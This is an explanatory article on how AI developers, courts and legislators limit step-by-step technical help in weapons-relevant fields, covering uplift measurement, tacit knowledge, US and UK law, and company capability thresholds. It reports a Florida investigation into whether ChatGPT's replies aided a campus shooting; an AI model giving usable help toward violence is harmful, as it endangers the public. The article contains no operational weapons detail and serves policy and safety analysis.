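# Limits on step-by-step help from AI systems in weapons-relevant and other dual-use fields

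## What counts as step-by-step help, and what is uplift?

AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language can explain a laboratory method, put its steps in order and work out why an attempt went wrong. Such help is useful in medicine, industry and network defence, but some of it would also help a person who wants to build a weapon or attack a computer network. Developers therefore limit how much technical detail their systems give about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, explosives and cyber security, and the evidence is richest for biology.

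Knowledge, tools or work that serve both legitimate and harmful ends are *dual use*. In trade law, EUR-Lex, the European Union's online library of its law, describes dual-use items as goods, software or technology that "can be used for both civil and military purposes". Biologists usually draw a different contrast. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) describes the dual-use threat as the potential for the same research to serve peaceful purposes or to serve warfare and terrorism. That is closer to the difficulty with AI systems, where the risk of answering a technical question depends on the asker's purpose, which the wording seldom reveals.

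Much of what a chatbot can tell people is already in textbooks, so counting alarming answers is a poor way to measure danger. Researchers instead ask about *uplift*, which is what a person can do with the system that they could not do without it. The *baseline* is whatever resources researchers assume the person has anyway, such as the internet, though what it should include is disputed.

### From a fact to a diagnosis

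Suppose that a car engine turns over but will not start, and the owner asks a chatbot about it. At minimum, the chatbot could state a fact, such as that a petrol engine needs fuel, air and a spark. It could also give an overview of how the fuel system, ignition and sensors work together and which of them tend to fail, but the owner still would not know how to do the repair. An ordered procedure would list which parts to check, in what order, and include disconnecting the battery before touching the pump. Specific values would make the procedure usable on this particular car, since checking the fuel pressure is of little use if the owner doesn't know what the gauge should read. The chatbot could go further still and diagnose the owner's own failed attempt. For example, the owner might send a photograph and write that the new pump hums, but the engine catches and then dies after ten seconds,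 and the chatbot might identify a connector that is not fully seated.

*Procedural help* covers the ordered procedure, the specific values and the diagnosis, because someone could act on them directly. Facts and overviews count as general explanation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from an association of large AI developers, gives a slightly wider list of worrying assistance: specialised knowledge, troubleshooting guidance and procedural instruction.

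Researchers who need to score thousands of answers want a more mechanical test. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is a study by Amazon staff and outside CBRN specialists. It counts a response as instruction if it gives detailed information on "how something should be done, operated, or assembled". The researchers find such responses by comparing the vocabulary with a validated set of instructional and technical markers. This method detects the form of an instruction, which a confident but incorrect procedure can share with a correct one. They therefore assess quality separately, by whether the model teaches as accurately, clearly and deeply as an experienced educator with a doctorate in the subject.

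The length of an answer is a poor measure of how much it helps. A pump owner who is stuck and asks "is it normal that the pump hums like this?" may get a one-word answer that helps more than a long repair guide would.

### What text conveys poorly

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people pick up by doing and that written instructions convey poorly, which is why someone can follow a good recipe and still produce a bad loaf. Jefferson and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". They also use the sociologist Harry Collins's classification of tacit knowledge, which is important for AI because only some kinds could ever be put into words.

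*Weak* tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done it because they were unable or unwilling to, or because it was impractical. A mechanic may know that one model's sensor malfunctions in damp weather and never have had a reason to record it. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is physical, like the feel of a bolt just before its thread strips, and has to be learned by practice. *Collective* tacit knowledge develops when people with different training work together for a time, as in a garage where the electrician and the engine builder have learned to understand each other's problems.

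Part of the case for taking this seriously in biology comes from observing beginners. Jefferson and colleagues draw on observers who followed undergraduate teams in iGEM, an annual competition to engineer living cells. The teams had considerable guidance from senior staff and a public registry of standard parts. One student planned to learn laboratory work alongside computer modelling but gave up after a few weeks because the project left too little time to learn the basics. Another observer recorded many cycles of failed experiments, with parts that did not work reliably from one laboratory to the next. Jefferson and colleagues also report a comparison from their workshop: aircraft consist of well-understood parts, but that does not enable a member of the public to build and fly one.

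An apprentice whose attempt fails can learn the probable cause from somebody who has seen the same failure before. A book cannot offer this kind of troubleshooting, because its author does not know what the reader did. An AI system sometimes can, if the user gives it a description or photograph of the failure. It does not give the user manual skill, but it may reduce the number of failures a beginner has to get through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, and notes that systems can now advise by video and audio while the user works.

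Developers test for this directly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a set of unpublished multiple-choice questions, written with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, in which the tacit-knowledge items are obscure to anyone outside the field and the troubleshooting items are known only to people who have tried the procedure themselves. The test is sensible but inherently limited. Any know-how that an expert can turn into a question with a correct option is of the weak kind, so a high score is little evidence about the somatic kind.

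Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research organisation RAND, think that safety assessments rely far too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a lone attacker who taught himself difficult chemical work, and earlier efforts to document laboratory procedures in full, to argue that language models can put the elements of success into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 and judged the guidance accurate, but these dialogues could not show whether a beginner could carry it out. Still, weak tacit knowledge, the kind that could be written down but hasn't been, is clearly shrinking as a barrier. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), which is not about weapons, presents models that infer the unspoken rules in experts' decisions and restate them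 as concrete steps for novices. If that works widely, the lack of written instructions will offer little protection, and the remaining barriers will be practice and teamwork.

### Why one missing stage can stop the whole

Making a weapon or carrying out an attack involves several *stages*, broadly planning, acquisition, production and release. Authors divide the process differently, some into five stages and some into eight or nine. A person who fails completely at any necessary stage fails altogether, however well they do the rest.

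Suppose a person must complete four independent stages and has an even chance at each. The chance of completing all four is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6%. Help that makes one stage certain only doubles this, to 12.5%. Help that raises every stage from one half to three quarters brings it to about 32%, five times the starting figure. If the person has no chance of completing one stage, perfect help with the other three changes nothing. So modest help across all the stages can matter more than excellent help with one, and a study of one stage cannot establish the overall risk. These figures are only an illustration, because real stages are not independent. A capable group tends to be capable throughout and can try again after a failure.

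In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people in an attack on the Tokyo underground with a chemical weapon it had made itself. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes the risk researcher David Manheim's view that the group had not worked out how to release the weapon. The death toll could have been many times higher.

In biology, much of the path to causing harm is physical. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) stresses that access to information is only one part of the chain, and that no harm follows until somebody has made, tested and released something. That point still holds, although the paper's finding that the models then available added little beyond what was on the internet is out of date. The Frontier Model Forum likewise acknowledges that information alone may not overcome the need for laboratory access and dangerous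 materials. Cyber attacks also have stages, but they don't require a laboratory, so text and code can cover far more of the path.

### The gain as a difference and as a ratio

Gupta and colleagues define CBRN uplift as the marginal increase in a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out an attack that is attributable to the model, relative to public tools alone. To turn that into a number, a researcher lets comparable groups attempt the same task (usually a harmless substitute), one with the AI system and one with the baseline only, and compares the success rates. There are two ways to compare them:

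*difference* = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

*ratio* = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

These can leave quite opposite impressions of the same technology, as some invented figures show.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio | Extra successes per 1,000 people who try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 5 | 4 |
| 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2 | 100 |
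| 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 | 200 |

The smallest gain in the table has the largest ratio because the unaided success rate it is divided by is very small. By contrast, where 40% of people succeed unaided, even a perfect assistant cannot raise the ratio above 2.5.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, nonetheless propose the ratio as the main measure. It has no units, so results from different tasks can be compared, and laypeople easily understand "five times". The paper suggests planning studies around the smallest effect that would worry anyone, with a ratio of 5 as its example. Hardly any result could exceed 5 in a task that a fifth or more of unaided people complete. When nobody succeeds unaided, the ratio becomes infinite, and the paper treats this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. That reasoning is sound if the true unaided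 success rate is zero, but a trial can only estimate that rate. If 20 people try without AI and all fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% at the usual 95% confidence, and a single chance success in the control group would make the ratio finite.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also uses a ratio, the expected probability of a successful attack with AI divided by the baseline probability. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses a difference, and measures risk instead of success. A developer first estimates the existing risk from how long it would take to cause harm and the share of novices willing to spend that long. The developer then estimates the risk with the assistant released and its safeguards working, and subtracts the existing risk. Unlike a trial, this method accounts for the possibility that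 an easier task may tempt people who would otherwise never have started. For a decision about public safety, a difference is more useful than a ratio, since multiplying the difference in success rates by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes. Any report of the ratio should at least include the two rates used to calculate it.

Organizations use "uplift" in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents that RAND researchers apply it to any increase in human performance from AI, that the UK's AI safety institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next, with no human in the comparison. The word also implies a gain, but the measured effect of access to AI may be zero or negative. A single success rate can hide where in a procedure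 AI helped, so *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends measuring success at several points along the way.

### Novices, trained people and experts

Uplift depends on both the person and the system, so the same answer can help one reader a great deal and another not at all. A novice working on a car needs to know the order of the steps and what the terms mean. A trained mechanic knows both and may need only a specification for an unfamiliar model. An engine designer, if the answer helps at all, may work faster or get an idea for something nobody has built.

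The novices in these studies usually have some background. Gupta and colleagues required participants in their biology group to have completed at least one relevant college-level course, and excluded anyone with a degree in the field. They set no minimum for the nuclear group. Results for people with some training do not carry over to complete beginners or doctoral students.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers agree most firmly on watching for uplift to low-skilled people, though several also watch for help to people with doctorates who might create something new and worse. Few people have both the skill and the wish to do mass harm. Transformer points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, while biological attacks remain extremely rare. An AI system that supplies the skill increases the number of people who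 could have both. The concern about experts is that they need less help and could do more damage with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the question of which group gains more from present systems as still under debate.

### A limit on the model and a limit on the answer

Public argument about "what AI is allowed to say" tends to merge two rules. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a model's developer or a regulator requires stronger safeguards. It applies to the model as a whole, and the usual test is uplift, meaning whether people of a certain skill could get significantly further with the system than with the baseline. An *answer limit* is the rule on how specific and usable the content of a single response may be, and it applies to each request separately. In the car example, the threshold would depend on whether owners with the chatbot repair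 more engines, while the answer limit would determine whether a particular reply may include the fuel pressure.

In practice, developers may limit the answers a model gives because of a judgement about its capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how, in 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models could help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with stronger filters on what users ask and what the models return. A model can also decline to give a detailed answer without having reached any capability threshold.

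An AI system can break the limit on step-by-step help without breaking the limit on uplift. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, plans made with the model's help sometimes earned expert-level ratings for instruction, but the study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. In the other domains, as far as the trial could detect, detailed answers added little to what participants could do with a search engine. Uplift can also occur without step-by-step help, since a patient user may collect a hundred general answers, each well within the limit, and end up able to do something new.

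## How much technical instruction does the law allow?

Legislators and judges were deciding how much weapons instruction to permit long before anyone could ask a chatbot for it. Their rules depend on what the information is, what the person sharing it intends, and who receives it. Suppose a town worries that burglars are learning to pick locks. A rule on content could ban lock-picking lessons altogether. A rule on intent could punish only a teacher who wants the pupils to break into houses, or who knows that one of them plans to. A rule on recipients could let the teacher admit only licensed locksmiths. The rule on content is the easiest to apply to a machine, but it restricts honest learners the most. The rule on intent spares them, but it depends on a teacher who can form some view of the pupil.

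### Information that is dangerous in itself

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The US government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop it under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act protects "restricted data", which includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified them. It forbids anyone to disclose such data with reason to believe that the data will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. Whether the ban applies therefore depends mainly on the content of the information and only weakly on the publisher's state of mind, since the government does not have to show that the publisher wanted any harm.

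In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the magazine argued that Morland's material was already public. The government replied that it could classify even public information once somebody had collected and combined it into something dangerous. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against the technical parts of the article. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. He added that even where the facts were public, recognising the relevant ones and asking the right questions had taken expertise.

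Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled scientists. He thought it might still help a medium-sized country move faster, as "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". This is very close to the modern idea of uplift. The baseline was what a diligent reader could already find, and the gain was time saved on failed attempts. However, he had in mind a government with an industrial base, not a lone novice.

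Warren also compared the two mistakes he could make. A mistaken ban would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct it, whereas nobody could undo a nuclear war. But this argument would justify almost any ban if the imagined harm is large enough, however little the article adds to the chance of it. Warren partly addressed this problem by considering what the public would lose under a ban, and he saw no plausible reason why people needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. Developers of AI systems make much the same judgement when they let a model explain a subject in general but not in usable detail.

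The injunction lasted only months. The magazine asked the same court to lift it, arguing that later publications had made the ban pointless (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, second *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* opinion, 1979). According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *United States v. Progressive Inc.*, other newspapers published the information, the government gave up, and the article appeared in November 1979. No higher court decided whether Warren had been right. A ban on content is useful only while the content is scarce, and a ban on one publisher doesn't stop others from printing it.

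British law goes further in one respect, because it can punish the reader. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful to a person committing or preparing" terrorism. Since April 2019 it has also been an offence to view a document containing such information over the internet. The maximum sentence is 15 years, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the reader planned an attack.

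The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, narrowed the offence in *R v G* (2009). It held that the information must by its nature call for an explanation and must be likely to give practical assistance, so ordinary material such as a train timetable does not count, even if a terrorist might find it useful. The section also has a defence of reasonable excuse, which covers journalism and academic research, as well as people who neither knew nor had reason to believe that a document contained such information.

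Section 58 can probably apply to a chatbot's answer, since a "record" includes an electronic one and the user views it online. The user would then commit the offence, and a single answer could be enough. The company's position is less certain. It may store the same conversation on its servers, but it could argue that it had no reason to suspect what the conversation contained. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lists nine counter-terrorism measures, none of which changes section 58.

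### What the teacher intends or knows

The closest American counterpart is subsection 842(p) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, which covers explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, including chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It creates two offences. The first is teaching people to make or use such a weapon, or distributing information about how to do so, with the intent that somebody use the instruction for a federal crime of violence. The second is giving the same instruction to a particular person while knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

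The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains how the law took this form. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on teaching people to make explosives if the teacher intended or knew that the information would be used for a crime. Critics doubted that the ban was constitutional, and one senator pointed out that many people teach the use of explosives for legitimate work. Congress instead ordered a study, in which the Justice Department concluded that bomb-making manuals were easy to find, that criminals used them and would continue to, and that existing law left gaps. Even so, the ban passed only after efforts in three Congresses, and it was narrowed from any federal crime in Feinstein's first draft to crimes of violence.

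Requiring intent or knowledge helps the law survive challenges under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speaker intends to bring about imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. A bomb manual on a website seldom meets that test, because the reader may do nothing for months. But the Congressional Research Service notes that later decisions seem to leave more room to punish people who teach particular individuals how to commit a specific offence. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), for example, a federal appeals court let the relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book, which few publishers will do again.

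Subsection 842(p) can apply even to information found in a library. The Justice Department knew that manuals containing such information were widely available when it recommended the ban. A chemistry teacher may explain an explosive reaction to a class, and a mining engineer may train a blasting crew, but either could commit a crime by giving the same lesson to somebody who has just described a plan to blow up a building.

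### Who is allowed to learn it

Export law depends much more on the recipient. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and a company may need a licence before it gives a foreigner such information about a controlled item. Whether it needs one depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Explaining the technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States can also count as an export. The government can impose civil penalties on exporters even for honest mistakes.

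The regulations largely exempt published information, such as the contents of books, open websites and public conferences, as well as research that scientists intend to publish. A company may therefore need a licence to explain a process privately to one foreign engineer, but not to read a published paper on the same process to a large group of them. The exemption exists because export officials control trade and cannot usefully control what everyone can already read.

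The law can restrict advice even when nobody transfers a controlled item. Americans may not knowingly support a foreign chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programme without a licence, and support includes services. Separate rules on military goods restrict training and other assistance to foreigners. Spending a month helping a weapons laboratory to understand scientific papers can therefore be restricted as a service, even if the papers are public.

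These categories fit chatbots badly. A chatbot's training text may all be published, but its reply to a user is a new combination that nobody has published. Morland's article raised essentially the same question of whether the exemption covers the combination as well as its parts. Rules based on the recipient are easier for AI companies to apply than rules based on intent, because a company can check a customer's identity and employer but not their purpose.

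### The bird flu papers

A dispute in 2011 and 2012 showed how hard it is to publish the findings of dangerous research without the methods. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. Both groups submitted papers to leading journals. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but omit details that would let others repeat the work. The board had no legal power to stop publication. Nobody suspected the scientists of bad intent, so the board based its advice only on the papers' content.

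Public health researchers had good reasons to want the missing details, for instance to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Officials therefore considered giving the full methods only to people with a legitimate need, but they couldn't find a workable way to choose those people or to keep the material from spreading. Export law made selective sharing harder still, because sharing with foreigners might have required licences, whereas open publication would have been exempt. In March 2012, after Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised and clarified their papers, the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months.

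The United States handled Fouchier's manuscript through voluntary advice, but the Dutch government treated it as an export of dual-use technology and required him to get a licence before sending it to the American journal *Science*. He obtained one under protest. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court later set that ruling aside on procedural grounds.

The board's first recommendation resembles what developers now call a *safe completion*, where a model gives the permissible part of an answer and withholds the usable detail. A journal decides what to withhold once per paper, with experts and months of discussion, while a chatbot has to decide within seconds for every question. But unlike a journal, a chatbot can give different readers different versions.

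### Can a chatbot know what its user intends?

An AI system is not a person in law, so a prosecutor would have to charge the company behind it or someone who works there. Subsection 842(p) allows this because "any person" includes companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. Proving what the company knew is harder.

A user who asks how an industrial chemical behaves and gives no reason has revealed no intent to cause harm. If the user instead describes a plan to attack a crowd and then asks for help, that message would be strong evidence against a human instructor who went on to give the lesson. With a chatbot, no employee may ever have seen the message. The prosecutor would have to argue that the company knew what its software processed, or that it deliberately avoided finding out, and the law is unsettled on both arguments for AI systems. The case would be easier if a monitoring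 program had flagged the conversation and an employee had read it but left the account open.

A rule on intent works fairly well for a teacher because the teacher hears what the pupil says. But it gives companies a bad incentive. A company that reads suspicious conversations is more legally exposed than one that does not, so the rule may reward a company with millions of users for leaving them unread.

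Florida began to test a related theory in April 2026, when *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* announced an investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier. Under Florida law, anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime that somebody then commits or attempts may be treated as a principal, as if they had committed it themselves. Attorney General James Uthmeier said that ChatGPT would be facing murder charges if it were a person. Although this case involves a shooting, the legal theory would also apply to the weapons this section mainly covers.

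The "if" in Uthmeier's statement is its weak point. Prosecutors have long been able to charge companies, but Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* quotes Uthmeier as calling the possible criminality of a language model "uncharted territory". Even if the chatbot's replies would have been criminal coming from a human adviser, that would not prove that anyone at OpenAI had the state of mind the crime requires. Investigators seem to be looking for evidence about the company itself. Fortune (2026) reported that they had subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats to harm others, and its policies on reporting crime. These records could show what the company expected and how it prepared, which would help determine whether it was careless. Carelessness is easier to prove than intent but may not be enough for a charge of aiding murder.

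OpenAI denied responsibility. A spokeswoman said the information was publicly available and the chatbot had not encouraged illegal activity, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). *The Progressive* also argued that its information was public, but that defence is much stronger against a rule on content than against a charge of helping someone commit a crime. A man who gives a burglar a public street map, knowing what it is for, has still helped him. OpenAI's better defence is that it did not know what the information was for. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case, the US Supreme Court held unanimously that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely because they knew the group behind it used their services. However, a chatbot is less passive than a social network because it writes the reply.

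British law partly addresses the problem that a chatbot has no mental state. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the relevant mental state for bot-generated content is that of the person who may be assumed to control the bot. But the Act does not specify what control means, as Hall (2025) points out in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, his annual report as the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation. He adds that draft guidance from the regulator, Ofcom, treated bots as simple tools for posting pre-programmed content. A generative chatbot therefore has no obvious controller. The developer that trained it, any company that built a service on it, and the user who wrote the request each have some control.

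Hall also doubts that moderators, human or automated, could apply UK terrorism law accurately to online material, since they would have to infer mental states and rule out defences. He expects services to remove terrorist content under simpler rules, such as those on violence. Companies will probably treat technical instruction the same way. A filter can recognise a request about explosives more easily than it can tell a plotter from a journalist, so a company that wants to stop the plotter will tend to restrict the answer for both.

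Legislators can avoid the problem by punishing poor precautions instead of guilty knowledge. In March 2026 the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, approved amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill that would have done this. Under the wording recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a chatbot provider that identified a risk of certain content would commit an offence if it took no steps to "mitigate or manage those risks" before release. The maximum sentence was five years. According to the law firm RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), the content covered for adult users was material promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety. That definition does not clearly include a neutral technical explanation, even a very useful one. The proposal would also have required companies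 to assess risks, which would have reduced their incentive to remain unaware of them.

The government opposed the criminal offence and preferred to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the wider Act received Royal Assent at the end of April 2026 and that ministers were still considering further measures on chatbots.

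### What the AI rules regulate

The main rules written for advanced AI require developers to consider what the whole model could help people do, with almost no regard for the user's intent. They use different versions of the idea of uplift to describe this help.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the government about the training and testing of very powerful models. Part of the definition was that a model could pose a serious risk by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies had to report such a model even if they had added safeguards, such as refusals, to stop users from reaching the dangerous capability. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

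The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, uses similar language but focuses on different actors. Its description of CBRN risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. The second part covers experts as well as novices. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act obliges every provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, and following the code is one way to show compliance. Those duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026.

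*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the code's instructions for turning such phrases into a working limit. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The code lets each company decide what counts as "significantly".

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers "catastrophic risk", one form of which is a model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon. The assistance counts only if it threatens to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The law's main duties fall on large frontier developers, defined as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that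 have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As METR quotes the law, these developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess capability thresholds.

California requires a company to "comply with" its published framework. If that framework limits how detailed an answer may be, breaking the limit could violate state law, even though the state sets no such limit itself. This gives companies a reason to publish careful promises, but also to keep them vague.

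New York's RAISE Act will bind large developers from 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 covered very serious harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model, for example through a biological or nuclear weapon. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the basis of amendments that brought it closer to California's law. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, voluntary draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that developers anticipate misuse, measure the risk and manage it before release. Its second version appeared in January 2025.

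| Text | How it describes the danger | Whom it binds | When | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | Developers of very powerful models | October 2023 to January 2025 | Reports to the government |
| Code of Practice (EU) | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" | Companies that sign; the AI Act binds the rest | Published July 2025; the Act's duties began in August 2025 | Assessment and reduction of the model's risks |
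| Senate Bill 53 (California) | "expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon | Large frontier developers | Since 1 January 2026 | A published framework that the company follows |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Harm "caused or materially enabled" by a model (2025 bill) | Large developers | From 1 January 2027 | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| NIST draft guidance (US) | Deliberate misuse of a model to cause harm | Nobody | Second draft, January 2025 | Voluntary management of misuse risk |

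None of these texts limits the content of a single answer. To establish a breach, an investigator who obtained one alarming conversation would still need to show that the developer had neglected its assessment or departed from its own framework. In Britain the same conversation might be enough to prosecute the user under section 58. The older laws can cover a particular piece of instruction, but they were written for human readers and teachers. Because the AI rules apply to developers and concern the model as a whole, companies largely decide through their own content policies how much detail one reply may contain.

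The American order and the European code both refer to a model lowering barriers, which requires a baseline for comparison. California's phrase, "expert-level assistance", instead describes the quality of the help. Gupta and colleagues found that a model can give instruction of expert quality without measurably improving what people achieve. On its face, California's wording could cover such a model where the European wording would not.

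California narrows the gap by excluding risks from information that the public can already find in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. This makes public information the baseline again, which revives the dispute over Morland's article. If a model arranges facts from twenty papers into one clear procedure, a company could argue that the information was already public, while a regulator could respond that no public source presented it in a similar form. The exclusion is even weaker for troubleshooting, because no public source addresses one user's particular mistake.

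The thresholds also leave out smaller attacks. If a model helped someone build a bomb that killed ten people, the attack would probably fall outside California's definition, though subsection 842(p) covers explosives regardless of the number of victims. A developer that complies fully with the AI law could therefore still be at risk under the criminal one.

Congress may yet restrict what states can require of AI developers. The Trump administration has tried for a year to override state AI laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade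 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced in July 2026, it would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up much of what California and New York require.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite of the bill by one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. The version introduced in July would preserve laws that apply to everyone, so a state could presumably still prosecute a company for aiding a crime, as Florida is considering.

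## When is a model judged capable enough to need stronger safeguards?

The laws in California and Europe leave developers to write their own capability thresholds, so a handful of companies largely decide, in their own policies, when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built its policy on what it calls *if-then* commitments. The *if* part has to state whose ability the model raises and what those people could then do, and the *then* part has to state how the company will respond.

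### The main thresholds side by side

Three documents matter most. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two weapons thresholds, called CB-1 and CB-2 in the company's reports on new models. They followed the CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 levels of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a "critical" level and, since April 2026, a lower "tracked" one.

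| Level | Whose ability | To do what | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Have adequate safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or the model by itself | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without a person | Have safeguards during development too |
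| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (until February 2026) | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain a CBRN weapon and use it | Filter dangerous answers and protect the model from theft |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 (until February 2026) | State programmes with moderate resources and their own experts | Develop CBRN weapons, for example new ones, or existing ones much faster | Go beyond the CBRN-3 protections |
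| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background | Make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe, and use it | Maintain or improve the CBRN-3 protections |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced teams | Develop a new weapon of this kind without a world-leading specialist | Extend the protections to more uses and advise policymakers |
| Google DeepMind, tracked | People with low to medium resources | Carry out CBRN attacks that cause significant but not severe harm | Judge the remaining risk acceptable before release |
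| Google DeepMind, critical | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale | Also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release |

Anthropic defines its CB-2 threshold in unusual detail. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit, and if the resulting weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic's example of such a team has millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading universities.

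OpenAI's two levels and Anthropic's current ones leave out nuclear and radiological weapons, although OpenAI has a separate legal compliance framework that covers all CBRN risks. The companies may have focused on biology because a pandemic could kill far more people than a radiological attack. But Gupta and colleagues' clearest result was in the radiological domain, the only one where they confirmed material uplift.

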